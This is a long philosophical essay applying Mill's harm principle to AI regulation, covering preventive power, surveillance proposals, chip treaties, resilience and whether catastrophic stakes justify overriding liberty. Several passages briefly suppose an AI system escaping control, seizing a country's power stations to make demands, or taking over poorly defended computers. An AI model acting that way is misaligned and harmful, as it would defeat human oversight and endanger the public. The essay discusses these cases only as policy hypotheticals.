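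An official can abuse preventive power without lying. Curtains help people hide stolen goods, cars help robbers escape, and chemistry lessons help poisoners. A minister who wanted to ban any of these could cite a true fact, and checking it would not reveal whether the minister cared about crime or just wanted more control. AI models are especially easy to restrict on such grounds because a model that helps with nearly everything does so for nearly every crime too.

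Punishment has a check that prevention lacks. A prosecutor has to point to something that happened, and the accused may have an alibi, but a person stopped beforehand by the state can rarely prove that he would have done nothing wrong. Prevention also affects many more innocent people. Suppose an AI company has 10 million customers, ten of whom are planning mass murder. An automatic check that catches nine of the ten but also flags one innocent customer in a thousand will flag about 10,000 innocent people. That may be acceptable if the company only asks them a question, but not if the police search their homes.

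### The Contagious Diseases Acts

Mill applied this warning to the Contagious Diseases Acts, which Parliament passed to reduce sexually transmitted disease in the army and navy. The Acts let the authorities make suspected prostitutes in certain garrison towns and ports undergo internal examinations, and detain infected women in hospital for up to nine months (McGlynn 2012, *John Stuart Mill on Prostitution*).

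Mill gave evidence to the Royal Commission of 1870 on the Contagious Diseases Acts on 13 May 1871. According to the transcript in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* (Mill and Taylor, 1984), the chairman told him the commissioners were satisfied that the police had not abused their powers. Mill replied that when a power is easy to abuse, "we ought always to presume that it will be abused", because officials who take great precautions at first are likely to relax them.

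Mill also argued that the Acts could not work without wide powers. Many women would deny being prostitutes, so the police needed discretion to decide whom to pursue. He had also heard supporters of the Acts say that women would evade them unless the powers were considerable. A preventive law can grow without anybody intending it to, because when people evade a narrow rule, their evasion becomes a reason to widen it.

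The history of the Acts fits this pattern. Hansard records that in May 1870 an MP read the House of Commons an article that called the first Act, passed in 1864, "merely tentative". Parliament replaced that Act in 1866 and greatly extended the law in 1869, by which time it covered 18 districts. Parliament did not repeal the Acts until 1886.

Mill wrongly said that the police could apprehend women on suspicion, and a commissioner, Sir John Pakington, corrected him. If a woman refused to submit to examination, the police had to take the case to a magistrate, who was bound to hear her side. Mill conceded that this was relevant, but answered that a policeman could still threaten a woman into signing the form that submitted her to examination "voluntarily". He admitted that he had no practical knowledge of how the Acts worked, so his evidence concerns what such powers tend to lead to, not what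 the police had done.

Mill probably meant by his presumption that legislators should imagine a power in the hands of careless or hostile officials and ask whether it would still be worth having. Taken literally, the presumption would rule out any police, since officers can abuse every power of arrest, but he was speaking of powers open to "very great abuse". He told Pakington that the state may avert a great evil by means no more objectionable than the evil itself. Compulsion to stamp out a disease would need "a very good prospect of complete extirpation".

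A law that let a minister halt any AI model "for reasons of national security" would do badly by this standard, because a minister who disliked a company could use it as easily as one who feared a pandemic. A law that let the minister halt a model only if it had failed a published test for help with pathogens would do better.

### When everything counts as harm

In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores and bars. The mayor, Richard Daley, said people were voting for "home values", children and the elderly; he did not argue that drinking was immoral. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) uses the vote to illustrate a wider change, in which campaigners who would once have condemned pornography, begging or drug use as wrong now described the damage these did to other people. New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, defended arresting people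 for graffiti and begging by arguing that such disorder leads to murder and robbery.

Harcourt concludes that the harm principle has collapsed "under the weight of its own success". The principle still requires harm before the state may interfere, but almost every proposal to restrict conduct now meets that requirement. People then argue about which harms are worse, and "on those issues, the harm principle is silent". Harcourt acknowledges that Feinberg's rules set aside minor harms and take account of probability. But when both sides can show serious harm, Feinberg leaves the choice to the legislator's judgement.

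Small risks of catastrophe could remove what is left of the limit on society's jurisdiction. Huemer (2020) estimates in *The Case for Tyranny* that if humanity lasts another million years, with a population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, 100 trillion people have yet to live. If teaching one more student about machine learning raised the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, the expected loss would be 100 lives. If that were enough to bring conduct within society's jurisdiction, the work of every teacher, programmer and chip designer would fall within it.

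Mill's requirement of a definite risk rules out this argument, because nobody has evidence for the one-in-a-trillion figure or can describe how the student would cause the disaster. The requirement still protects students, hobbyists and most users of AI, but not the developers of the most capable models, whose products and tests have already contributed to real attacks. Harcourt is largely right that the principle excludes nothing in the developers' case, so whether to restrain them has to be decided by weighing costs and benefits, the second step of Mill's test.

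Opponents of restraint also appeal to harm, as Harcourt found in the debate over drugs. Reformers who had called marijuana use a "victimless crime" later emphasised the damage done by the war on drugs. Critics of AI laws similarly argue that patients will die waiting for cures and that the state could become too powerful.

### Watching everybody

Huemer had found no very strong argument against libertarianism until he came to the one in his essay. He argues that technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can almost always turn it to bad ends. A terrorist could once kill thousands at most, and only a government could kill more. If the trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply, and among 8 billion people somebody will want to.

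He considers three responses:

- Governments could control only the most dangerous technologies. This has worked for nuclear weapons, but there may soon be too many such technologies to identify in advance.
- People could build defences. Huemer thinks defence usually loses, and cites the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, who told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would simply build more missiles, which were cheaper.
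- Everyone could live under constant observation, government officials included, so that others could step in when someone began to destroy the world.

Huemer doesn't welcome the third option, and ends by asking his readers for a better one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. In one form of policing he describes, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious activity, and officers would check what it found. He does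 not recommend building this now, and he discusses the danger that it would help a despot.

Universal surveillance is the most extreme form of prevention, because the authorities no longer need a reason to watch anyone in particular. Even if its software wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officers would go after 8,000 innocent people daily worldwide.

The greater drawback of surveillance is that it could lead to a tyranny nobody could remove. Suppose surveillance cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but created a 10% chance of permanent worldwide despotism. Surveillance would then be worth having only if the despotism were less than half as bad as extinction. These percentages are invented, but anyone who recommends surveillance needs some view of how likely despotism is. An anonymous reader told Huemer that the state has historically been the best means of ruining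 whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this point doesn't help against crazy individuals.

His answer is fair, but the argument applies only once individuals can destroy the world cheaply, which frontier AI does not yet allow. Training a leading model is very expensive, and most people use such models through a company that can refuse to serve them. While both remain true, governments can still use his first option and control only the most dangerous technologies.

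### Watching the chips

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) proposes an extreme version of that first option, a treaty that would gather the specialised chips for training and running large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Yudkowsky says openly that if diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons.

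He defends this by distinguishing state force from vigilante violence. In a well-run state, people can learn the rules and avoid punishment by obeying them, as taxpayers do, but nobody can reliably avoid a vigilante's violence. He also thinks private attacks on AI companies would achieve nothing, because other researchers and companies would carry on.

Yudkowsky denies that a ban requires a worldwide tyranny. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making ordinary people answer to inspectors, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring them. He says that, for nearly everyone, a rule against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips would add very little to what they must not do.

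Mill's warning has less force against this plan than against Bostrom's tags. Inspectors would watch buildings full of expensive equipment rather than people, and nobody could commit the offence by accident. But a predictable law can still be unjust, as Yudkowsky acknowledges with the example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest. The Contagious Diseases Acts were also unjust, even though the women they targeted could learn the rules.

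The plan may not stay narrow either. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $2,400 in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. Inspectors would then have to search offices and bedrooms, or governments would have to stop scientists from discovering better methods. Each extension would be a response to real evasion, as Mill feared in 1871. Yudkowsky could reply that a ban needs to last only until people learn to build such systems safely, but nobody knows how long that would take.

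Mill's writing on treaties suggests another test. In an 1870 essay reprinted in the *Collected Works*, he held that nations are equals, and that a treaty should not restrict one nation in its own affairs in ways that do not apply to the rest, except perhaps as a temporary penalty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail this test because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. A ban on superintelligence would pass if it bound the United States and China as strictly as Iceland.

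### Narrow rules to forestall a monopoly

Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, fears the state more than Yudkowsky does and doubts that AI will try to kill everyone. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball (2026) opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses, but supports rules to prevent catastrophes that people might cause with AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants.

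Three of Ball's reasons are familiar: such catastrophes are very bad, defending the country is part of what a state is for, and a company has too little incentive to prevent damage far larger than its own value. His fourth reason is that he expects security agencies to try to keep a model for themselves once they realise that they, or an enemy, could use it as a weapon. A state monopoly of advanced AI would be an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and would deprive everyone else of its benefits. Ball therefore thinks people who distrust the state should define its role before the state does so itself. He would put private institutions between the government and the developers.

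Narrow rules may give the state a starting point for broader control. The Contagious Diseases Acts began as a tentative measure and grew, and one of Ball's readers feared that even a light review of models before release could become full control under a later administration. But officials do not always wait for a new law. In June 2026, without a catastrophic-risk statute, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off users who were not US nationals. If the choice is between a defined power and an improvised one, Mill's argument favours the defined power, since a court can at least tell when officials have exceeded it.

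*AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, in the magazine Compact, attacks Ball's position on different grounds. Classical liberals oppose intervention in industry because they expect it to lead to tyranny, but the article argues that many people in the AI industry believe they are themselves building an instrument of world government. They took the idea from Bostrom's concept of a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If they are right, leaving the industry alone is also a "top-down project to remake the world".

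Ball replied that he does not think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was unpredictable and largely imposed on people but turned out for the better. He added that opposing it at the time would not have been crazy. Compact printed his reply in an update and called it well put.

The reply addresses only the part of the criticism about a singleton, since a company could gain alarming power over people without governing the world, as factory owners did during the Industrial Revolution. Limiting what they could do to their workers took laws as well as economic growth.

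### Absorbing the harm

A society could also make itself harder to hurt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They accept that AI will transform society, but expect human and organisational change to limit how fast this happens. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would itself make society less resilient.

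Resilience against AI might mean backup power for hospitals, faster repair of software flaws, and stocks of vaccines and masks. Some of this involves coercion, since a government may have to tax people or make an electricity company improve its security. But it doesn't require anyone to guess who will commit a crime, so officials have fewer chances to abuse such guesses.

Mill made a similar choice in 1871. He opposed detaining infected women but wanted hospitals to treat their disease on the same terms as any other, which he called "not preventive but remedial". One of his reasons, that the state should not make vice safe in advance, does not apply to AI. But hospitals can also treat patients without anyone deciding who is to blame, and that advantage is relevant to AI.

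Better defences also weaken the case for restraint. If they cut the death toll of a possible attack from 100,000 to 10,000, the attack would have to be ten times as probable to justify the same restriction.

So far, governments and companies seem to have worked much less on resilience than on building AI. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* finds detailed plans for making AI systems more capable and aligning them with human values, but little discussion of preparing society to absorb these systems. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks, so some of that infrastructure may be becoming more fragile.

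Some harms are too large to recover from. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) objects that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The objection holds for efforts to recover afterwards, but some resilience measures would also make extinction less likely. Well-defended computers would be harder for a rogue AI system to take over, and a pathogen would infect fewer people if they had good masks and clean indoor air.

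Huemer's claim that defence usually loses is a more general objection. It applies better to missiles than to software, since a company can copy one repair to a billion computers at almost no cost, though many owners will be slow to install it. Vaccines are slower still, because someone has to design, make and deliver them while people are dying. Resilience might only briefly delay a system much more capable than its defenders. It is therefore a good substitute for restraint against most hacking, a partial one against engineered diseases, and a poor one against loss of control of a superintelligence.

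### Safeguards

Mill's reasons for distrusting preventive power suggest how to limit it where a government does need it over AI. Since almost any conduct makes some crime easier, the law should specify in advance which dangers and test results trigger the power, and an official who wants to add a new danger should have to ask the legislature. Officials could order a short emergency stop while the legislature decides.

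The rule should also apply to every developer whose model meets the same conditions. Mill objected to the Contagious Diseases Acts partly because they singled out one group, and a government in dispute with an AI company would be tempted to single out that company. A general rule makes this harder because the government would also have to stop companies it favours.

Mill wanted a woman accused of prostitution to have a lawyer and all the protections of an ordinary trial. His point about the "voluntary" form also applies to an AI company, even though it has plenty of lawyers. A regulator might privately advise a company to withdraw a model and hint at trouble if it refuses. If the company complies, there is no order for a court to review. The law should therefore require the regulator to put any request to withdraw a model in writing, with reasons. It should also let both the company and its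 customers challenge the request, because the customers lose the model and may care more than the company does.

Expiry dates would help against the slow growth of preventive power. Mill wrote in his essay on treaties that nations cannot rightly bind themselves "beyond the period to which human foresight can be presumed to extend", and for AI that period is short. If a law lapsed after three years, its supporters would have to show that it still worked, whereas opponents of the Contagious Diseases Acts had to campaign for years to get rid of them. But an expiry date could be disastrous for a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, because a lapse of one week would let developers release models that nobody could recall. Such a ban should stay in force until the legislature has voted on it.

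Finally, legislators should compare the power they give the state with the power they leave in private hands. Mill says the state must keep "a vigilant control" over any power it lets one person hold over others. He was writing about husbands and fathers, but his wording is general, and a company whose agents can break into other people's computers has this kind of power.

Mill did not think a state takeover was the answer. If the railways, banks, universities and large companies all became branches of the government, he wrote, no free press or elected legislature could make the country free "otherwise than in name", and the danger would grow as the administration became more efficient. A despot today depends on thousands of officials, some of whom refuse orders or talk to journalists, and AI agents could replace many of them. A company that controlled such agents would be dangerous for the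 same reason, but it would not usually also have an army or prisons. An agency with the power to stop a model should therefore not be allowed to keep it for its own use, because otherwise the agency would gain most from stopping the most powerful models.

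## Whether catastrophic stakes can override the harm principle

It is hard to say whether Mill would let a government ignore the harm principle if it believed everyone might die, because two of his claims seem to conflict. He presents the principle as "entitled to govern absolutely" the way society compels individuals. But he also declines to rely on "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility", and he calls utility, or general happiness, "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions". If happiness is what finally matters, it is puzzling why anyone should obey a rule when doing so would be disastrous. Philosophers call this the absolutism problem.

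### When a government would need an override

Most proposals to restrain AI developers do not require overriding the harm principle. A company that poses a definite risk to other people is already within society's jurisdiction, so restraining it applies the principle. Once the Hugging Face break-in has given a government jurisdiction over OpenAI's tests, the government may also give some weight to the more speculative danger of extinction when it decides how strict to be.

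Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, argues that Mill's case depends on distinguishing between reasons for interfering, whatever kind of conduct is at issue. Preventing harm to others is always a relevant reason, and mere dislike never is. A government seeking to restrain AI therefore could not add to its case the disgust some people feel at machines that imitate friendship.

The principle also allows a government to compel some people who have endangered nobody, such as reluctant witnesses, though Mill wants "a much more cautious exercise of compulsion" when someone has merely failed to prevent an evil. If an AI system had escaped and only one retired engineer knew how to shut it down, a government could make her help under the principle.

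An override becomes necessary in stranger cases. Suppose a mathematician is working on a theorem that might one day make training cheaper, which might then lead somebody to lose control of an AI system. Nobody has evidence for any of these steps, so the risk is not definite. Or suppose officials want to silence a writer who says the danger from AI is imaginary, because they fear his readers will stop taking precautions.

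Cases involving self-regarding conduct are harder to construct, since conduct that affects nobody else rarely has to stop for other people's safety, but a threat can create one. Suppose fanatics who hate alcohol have stolen a deadly pathogen and will release it unless the government forbids people to drink wine at home. A ban would require overriding the harm principle on the harm-causation reading, because the drinkers endanger nobody, but not on the harm-prevention reading, because the ban's purpose is to prevent deaths. An escaped AI system that controlled a country's power stations could make an equally arbitrary demand.

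### How firmly the rule holds

The jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, himself a utilitarian, thought Mill's two claims could not both be true. According to Gray (1979), in *Mill*, Stephen argued in 1873 that if only happiness is valuable in itself, the value of liberty depends on its consequences, and security or order may often matter more. Stephen, following Bentham, even counted the pleasure people take in seeing those they hate suffer. Mill ignores such feelings, along with a religious bigot's distress at how his neighbours live. A consistent utilitarian would have to count them, so Ten concludes that Mill is not one. If Ten is right, Mill would give no weight to the fanatics' loathing of wine, but he could consider the deaths they threaten.

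Other philosophers have tried to show that utility can support an absolute rule. Ten discusses an argument by Rolf Sartorius that if most interferences of a certain kind do more harm than good, and officials cannot reliably identify the exceptions, then officials would do best never to interfere. Sartorius himself thought that some exceptions were easy to identify, such as making motorcyclists wear helmets.

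His argument is weakest when the stakes are high. Suppose officials declare 1,000 emergencies, of which only one is real, and each false alarm does as much damage as 100 deaths. A rule against ever acting avoids damage equal to 99,900 deaths. This outweighs the loss if the real emergency would have killed 10,000 people, but not if it would have killed a billion. Officials' poor judgement is therefore not enough to justify an absolute rule, unless false alarms can also be catastrophic.

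The philosopher R. M. Hare defends firm rules on related grounds. He argues that in everyday life people lack the time and information to calculate consequences, so they should train themselves to follow good rules and to feel repugnance at breaking them, even on the rare occasions when breaking them is right. Ten argues in reply that Mill could not want people to hold the liberty principle so rigidly, because he feared beliefs that harden into dogma. Ten seems right about Mill, though an official who felt some repugnance at using emergency powers would probably use them better.

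Gray finds a different defence in the work of David Lyons and others. On this reading, the principle of utility means that only happiness is valuable for its own sake, but it does not oblige anyone to maximise happiness. An act is morally wrong only if punishing it would do the most good, where punishment includes public disapproval and a guilty conscience. So even if a single breach of the liberty principle would maximise happiness, that is no moral reason to commit it. But this defence protects the liberty principle less in an emergency than it seems to. If a minister let millions die to protect a week of wine-drinking, blaming the minister would probably do a great deal of good, because later ministers would take more care. Ten also objects that a utilitarian has to approve of penalties whenever they maximise happiness, whether or not the penalised conduct is immoral.

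Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, defends a much firmer rule. He argues that Mill wants to maximize each person's happiness, rather than a total in which one person's gain can offset another's loss. He also holds that the security people feel when society protects their rights is infinitely more valuable than any lower pleasure that conflicts with it. On this view, no amount of satisfaction among people who disapprove of wine could justify banning it.

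Riley thinks the right to harmless conduct can safely be absolute because interfering with such conduct cannot protect anybody. If B is disgusted that A reads a book defending atheism, stopping A only encourages B to demand that others stop too, so society should punish B instead. That is good advice about most bullies, but it fails against a blackmailer whom nobody can catch in time. Banning wine for a week to satisfy the fanatics might encourage later threats, but it could still save millions of lives. Riley accepts exceptions to other rights, and suggests that killing an innocent bystander might be permissible if nothing else would stop a bomber from murdering thousands. If a government may do that, it is hard to believe that it may not ban wine for a week to save millions.

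Riley's absolute right would not help AI developers, because training and selling models is social conduct. He thinks a right to social conduct gives way if the conduct "credibly risks" violating a more important right. He needs a limit such as "credibly" because, if security is infinitely more valuable than lower pleasures, even a one-in-a-trillion gain in security would otherwise outweigh all the convenience that AI provides.

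Turner (2013), in *The absolutism problem in On Liberty*, explains the rule as Mill's way of giving authority over each matter to whoever is likely to judge it best. On this view, an adult is normally the best judge of his own good, so he has the right to decide about it even when he decides badly. Riley objects that Mill knew how foolish people can be, and so knew that others would sometimes judge better. Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, thinks Mill might well have relaxed his ban on paternalism if he had known modern psychology.

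This approach is helpful for emergencies, whatever its merits as an account of paternalism. Turner traces Mill's idea of competence to Bentham, for whom it included expertise, concern for the public good and the capacity to act. An AI company may know more about its model than any ministry does, but its shareholders want the model released. In a similar situation, Mill recommended that Parliament decide that there should be a law and a small expert commission write it. An emergency law for AI could likewise have engineers from several organisations report what a system was doing and leave the decision to officials who answer to voters.

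Those officials still could not silence a writer who thinks the danger is imaginary. Turner argues that Mill would let the public reconsider many of his institutional proposals but not give up free discussion, which people need to improve at all. Mill considers the objection that governments have to act on fallible opinions, as when they levy taxes and make wars. He answers that "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving our opinion" is what justifies acting on it. A government that silenced sceptics about AI would therefore lose much of its reason to trust its own judgment of the danger. This argument is strong against censorship during the months or years that an AI policy lasts, but much weaker against blocking, for an hour, a hoax message that tells people to reconnect infected computers.

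Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows exceptions more readily. He suggests that Mill could treat rights as secondary principles, which people follow almost without question because doing so usually promotes happiness. They would set one aside only when following it was clearly worse or when two principles conflicted. Alternatively, rights might protect especially important goods, which outweigh lesser goods but not equally important ones. Both versions would permit a temporary ban on wine to save millions of people, but not stopping the mathematician, because nobody can say that leaving her alone is clearly worse. This seems the most sensible reading for emergencies, though it implies that Mill exaggerated in writing "absolutely".

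### Mill's own exceptions

In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill writes that to save a life it may be a duty to steal food or medicine, or even to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him treat the patient. He adds that people usually say that what is just in ordinary cases is not just in this one, rather than calling the act a justified injustice.

Mill's passage about kidnapping a doctor to save a life shows that he would let people break even important rules of justice. It is weaker evidence that he would override the harm principle, because the kidnapper acts to prevent a death, and the principle allows coercion to prevent harm to others. The patient is also already ill and the doctor's help is necessary, so the passage doesn't justify detaining every doctor in a town in case someone falls ill. Similarly, a government could cite it for seizing a blameless company's computers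 to stop an attack in progress, but hardly for seizing them because an attack is conceivable.

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill also says he is "far from condemning" a temporary dictatorship in "cases of extreme exigency". He notes that free nations once conferred such power by their own choice. He excuses it, even for a strictly limited time, only if the dictator uses all of it to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom. His examples are Solon, who freed Athenians enslaved for debt, and Pittacus, who ruled Mytilene for ten years and then gave up power.

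A short emergency regime to recapture an escaped AI system could meet these conditions, assuming that a nation has to survive to be free. A dictatorship to prevent AI research for as long as the research remained dangerous could not, because nobody could say when the dictatorship would end. Mill also presumes that officials will abuse any power that is easy to abuse, which is another reason to insist on the time limit.

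In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill notes that ancient philosophers approved of laws regulating every part of private life. He says this "may have been admissible" in small republics surrounded by enemies, where even a short lapse of energy could be fatal and people "could not afford to wait" for the benefits of freedom. Someone who thinks that one careless AI experiment could kill everyone might say that the whole world is now in that position.

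The comparison between catastrophic AI risk and the dangers facing Mill's small republics is serious, but it gives weaker support for overriding the harm principle than it seems to. Almost any citizen of those republics might have had to fight, so almost any citizen's weakness might have mattered. The danger from frontier AI still comes from a few organisations, so regulating everyone's private life would do little to reduce it. Mill also says only that such control "may have been admissible" in those republics, and does not recommend it.

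Mill's exception for slavery is the one most relevant to irreversible harm. He agrees with the law that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. Society normally respects a person's voluntary choices out of consideration for his liberty, but a person who sells himself gives up "any future use of it beyond that single act". Mill concludes that a principle of freedom cannot give anyone a right to be "free not to be free". He says these reasons apply well beyond slavery but are limited by the necessities of life, which constantly require people to accept some restriction of their freedom.

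Mill's case against enforcing slavery contracts does not show that the state may stop anything that would end freedom for good, including extinction. Mill lets a man who has been warned of the danger cross an unsafe bridge, even though death would end his freedom as surely as slavery. Refusing to enforce a contract is also much milder than coercion. The law lets a man call himself a slave and obey someone every day, but will not force him to continue when he wants to leave.

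The slavery passage is more useful against permanent transfers of power. Suppose a country's voters irrevocably agreed to let an AI system govern them. Even if every voter agreed, the arrangement would resemble a slavery contract, and it would also bind their children, who had not agreed. By Mill's reasoning, later voters should be able to take the power back. The same objection would apply to a government that gave itself irrevocable emergency powers.

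### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes the most ambitious argument for an override, which appeals to the number of people who could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom gives much larger figures for a civilisation that spreads beyond the Earth.

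If this were the only consideration, it could justify almost any coercion. Imprisoning a million harmless programmers for life might do as much damage as 500,000 deaths. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, imprisoning them would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 20 billion. Bostrom does not recommend this. He treats reducing such risks as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good, and he acknowledges other moral ends, but the calculation itself does not rule out such coercion.

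Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it would give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of a good that is large enough. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger promises Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward, delivered by magic, in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the story almost certainly false, but he wants to maximise expected value and the mugger can always promise more, so he hands over the wallet. In politics, the same reasoning could be used to take away other people's liberty. Anyone who wanted to stop the mathematician could describe some way in which her theorem might end the world and, if the probability seemed too small, add more future lives to the number at stake.

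One reply is that speculation can favour either side, since her theorem might also be what lets somebody build AI safely. Suppose there is a two-in-a-trillion chance that stopping her prevents extinction and a one-in-a-trillion chance that it causes extinction. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, stopping her saves 10,000 lives in expectation. If the two chances are swapped, stopping her loses 10,000 lives in expectation. The decision would depend on a difference that nobody can measure, though this does not prove that the possibilities cancel out.

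A government could instead ignore very small probabilities altogether, but this is harder to defend than it sounds. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of swaps between lottery tickets, where each new ticket offers a prize ten times as good with 99.9% of the previous chance of winning. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the chance of winning is less than one in a billion trillion. To avoid ending up there, one must either refuse a swap that looks like an improvement or give up the assumption that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Fanaticism is therefore not just an elementary mistake, and some philosophers accept it.

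Mill does not have to solve this paradox, because his principle concerns when people may coerce others. Someone may give her own wallet to the mugger, but she needs evidence of a definite risk before she takes away another person's liberty, and a large number in a story is not evidence. People who think huge stakes justify coercion will answer that this requirement is itself only a rule, and that utility should override it when 10¹⁶ lives are at risk.

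The best reply is to accept that the stakes are huge and, as with universal surveillance, to count the risk of despotism too. Suppose each emergency measure adds a one-in-a-million chance of permanent despotism, and that despotism would be half as bad as extinction. A measure that removed a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then add 500,000 times as much expected loss as it removed. These numbers are invented, but states have often kept emergency powers, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to an obscure theorem. Sartorius's case for a firm rule is much stronger when false alarms can also be catastrophic.

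This reply does not protect a developer whose model poses a substantial and well-supported risk. A measure that removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would remove 2,000 times as much expected loss as it added. A risk of that size is also not a case of Pascal's mugging. It amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths among people already alive, so the threshold for restraint can take account of it without considering the next billion years. People who accuse every advocate of AI regulation of fanaticism overlook this. But the estimate still needs evidence, because anyone can call a guess "one in a thousand", including someone attempting a Pascal's mugging.

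### Extinction and permanent despotism

Mill would probably not have accepted Bostrom's way of counting lives. He cared about later generations, since he says that silencing an opinion robs "posterity as well as the existing generation", but robbing people who will exist is different from preventing people from existing. He was also willing to let the law limit births in an overcrowded country, so he was not trying to maximize the number of lives.

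Mill has another reason to treat extinction as uniquely bad. He grounds utility in "the permanent interests of a man as a progressive being". He means that people can improve through experience, discussion and choice, and that their happiness depends on being able to do so. Extinction would end all such improvement. A defender of overriding the harm principle can therefore argue that survival comes before liberty, because people must be alive to exercise it.

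But Mill says in the next sentence that these interests justify controlling people "only in respect to those actions of each ...". He therefore bases both the control and its limit on the same interests. Even if permanently supervising everyone's thoughts and pleasures kept people alive, it would destroy much of what Mill wanted to protect.

Mill makes a similar point about benevolent rulers in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He thinks a wise and good despot would also have to be "all-seeing", and describes the result as a man of "superhuman mental activity" managing a "mentally passive people". The people's intelligence and moral feelings would shrink because they had nothing important to decide. Mill considers a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in a civilised country, and his example is the mild rule of Augustus, which left the Romans too weak to resist Tiberius.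 A superintelligent AI system that governed to prevent catastrophes might meet his requirement that the ruler be all-seeing, but it would strengthen his objection that good despotism weakens people.

Extinction is still worse, if only because despotisms can end. Mill thought that a despot who really educated his people would eventually face demands for freedom, noting that the Jesuits had taught the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy. A human despot needs educated subjects to run the country, but one with capable AI systems might not, so despotism could stop ending this way. A government that wants to use AI to watch everyone for the sake of human survival should first have to show that people could later switch the system off.
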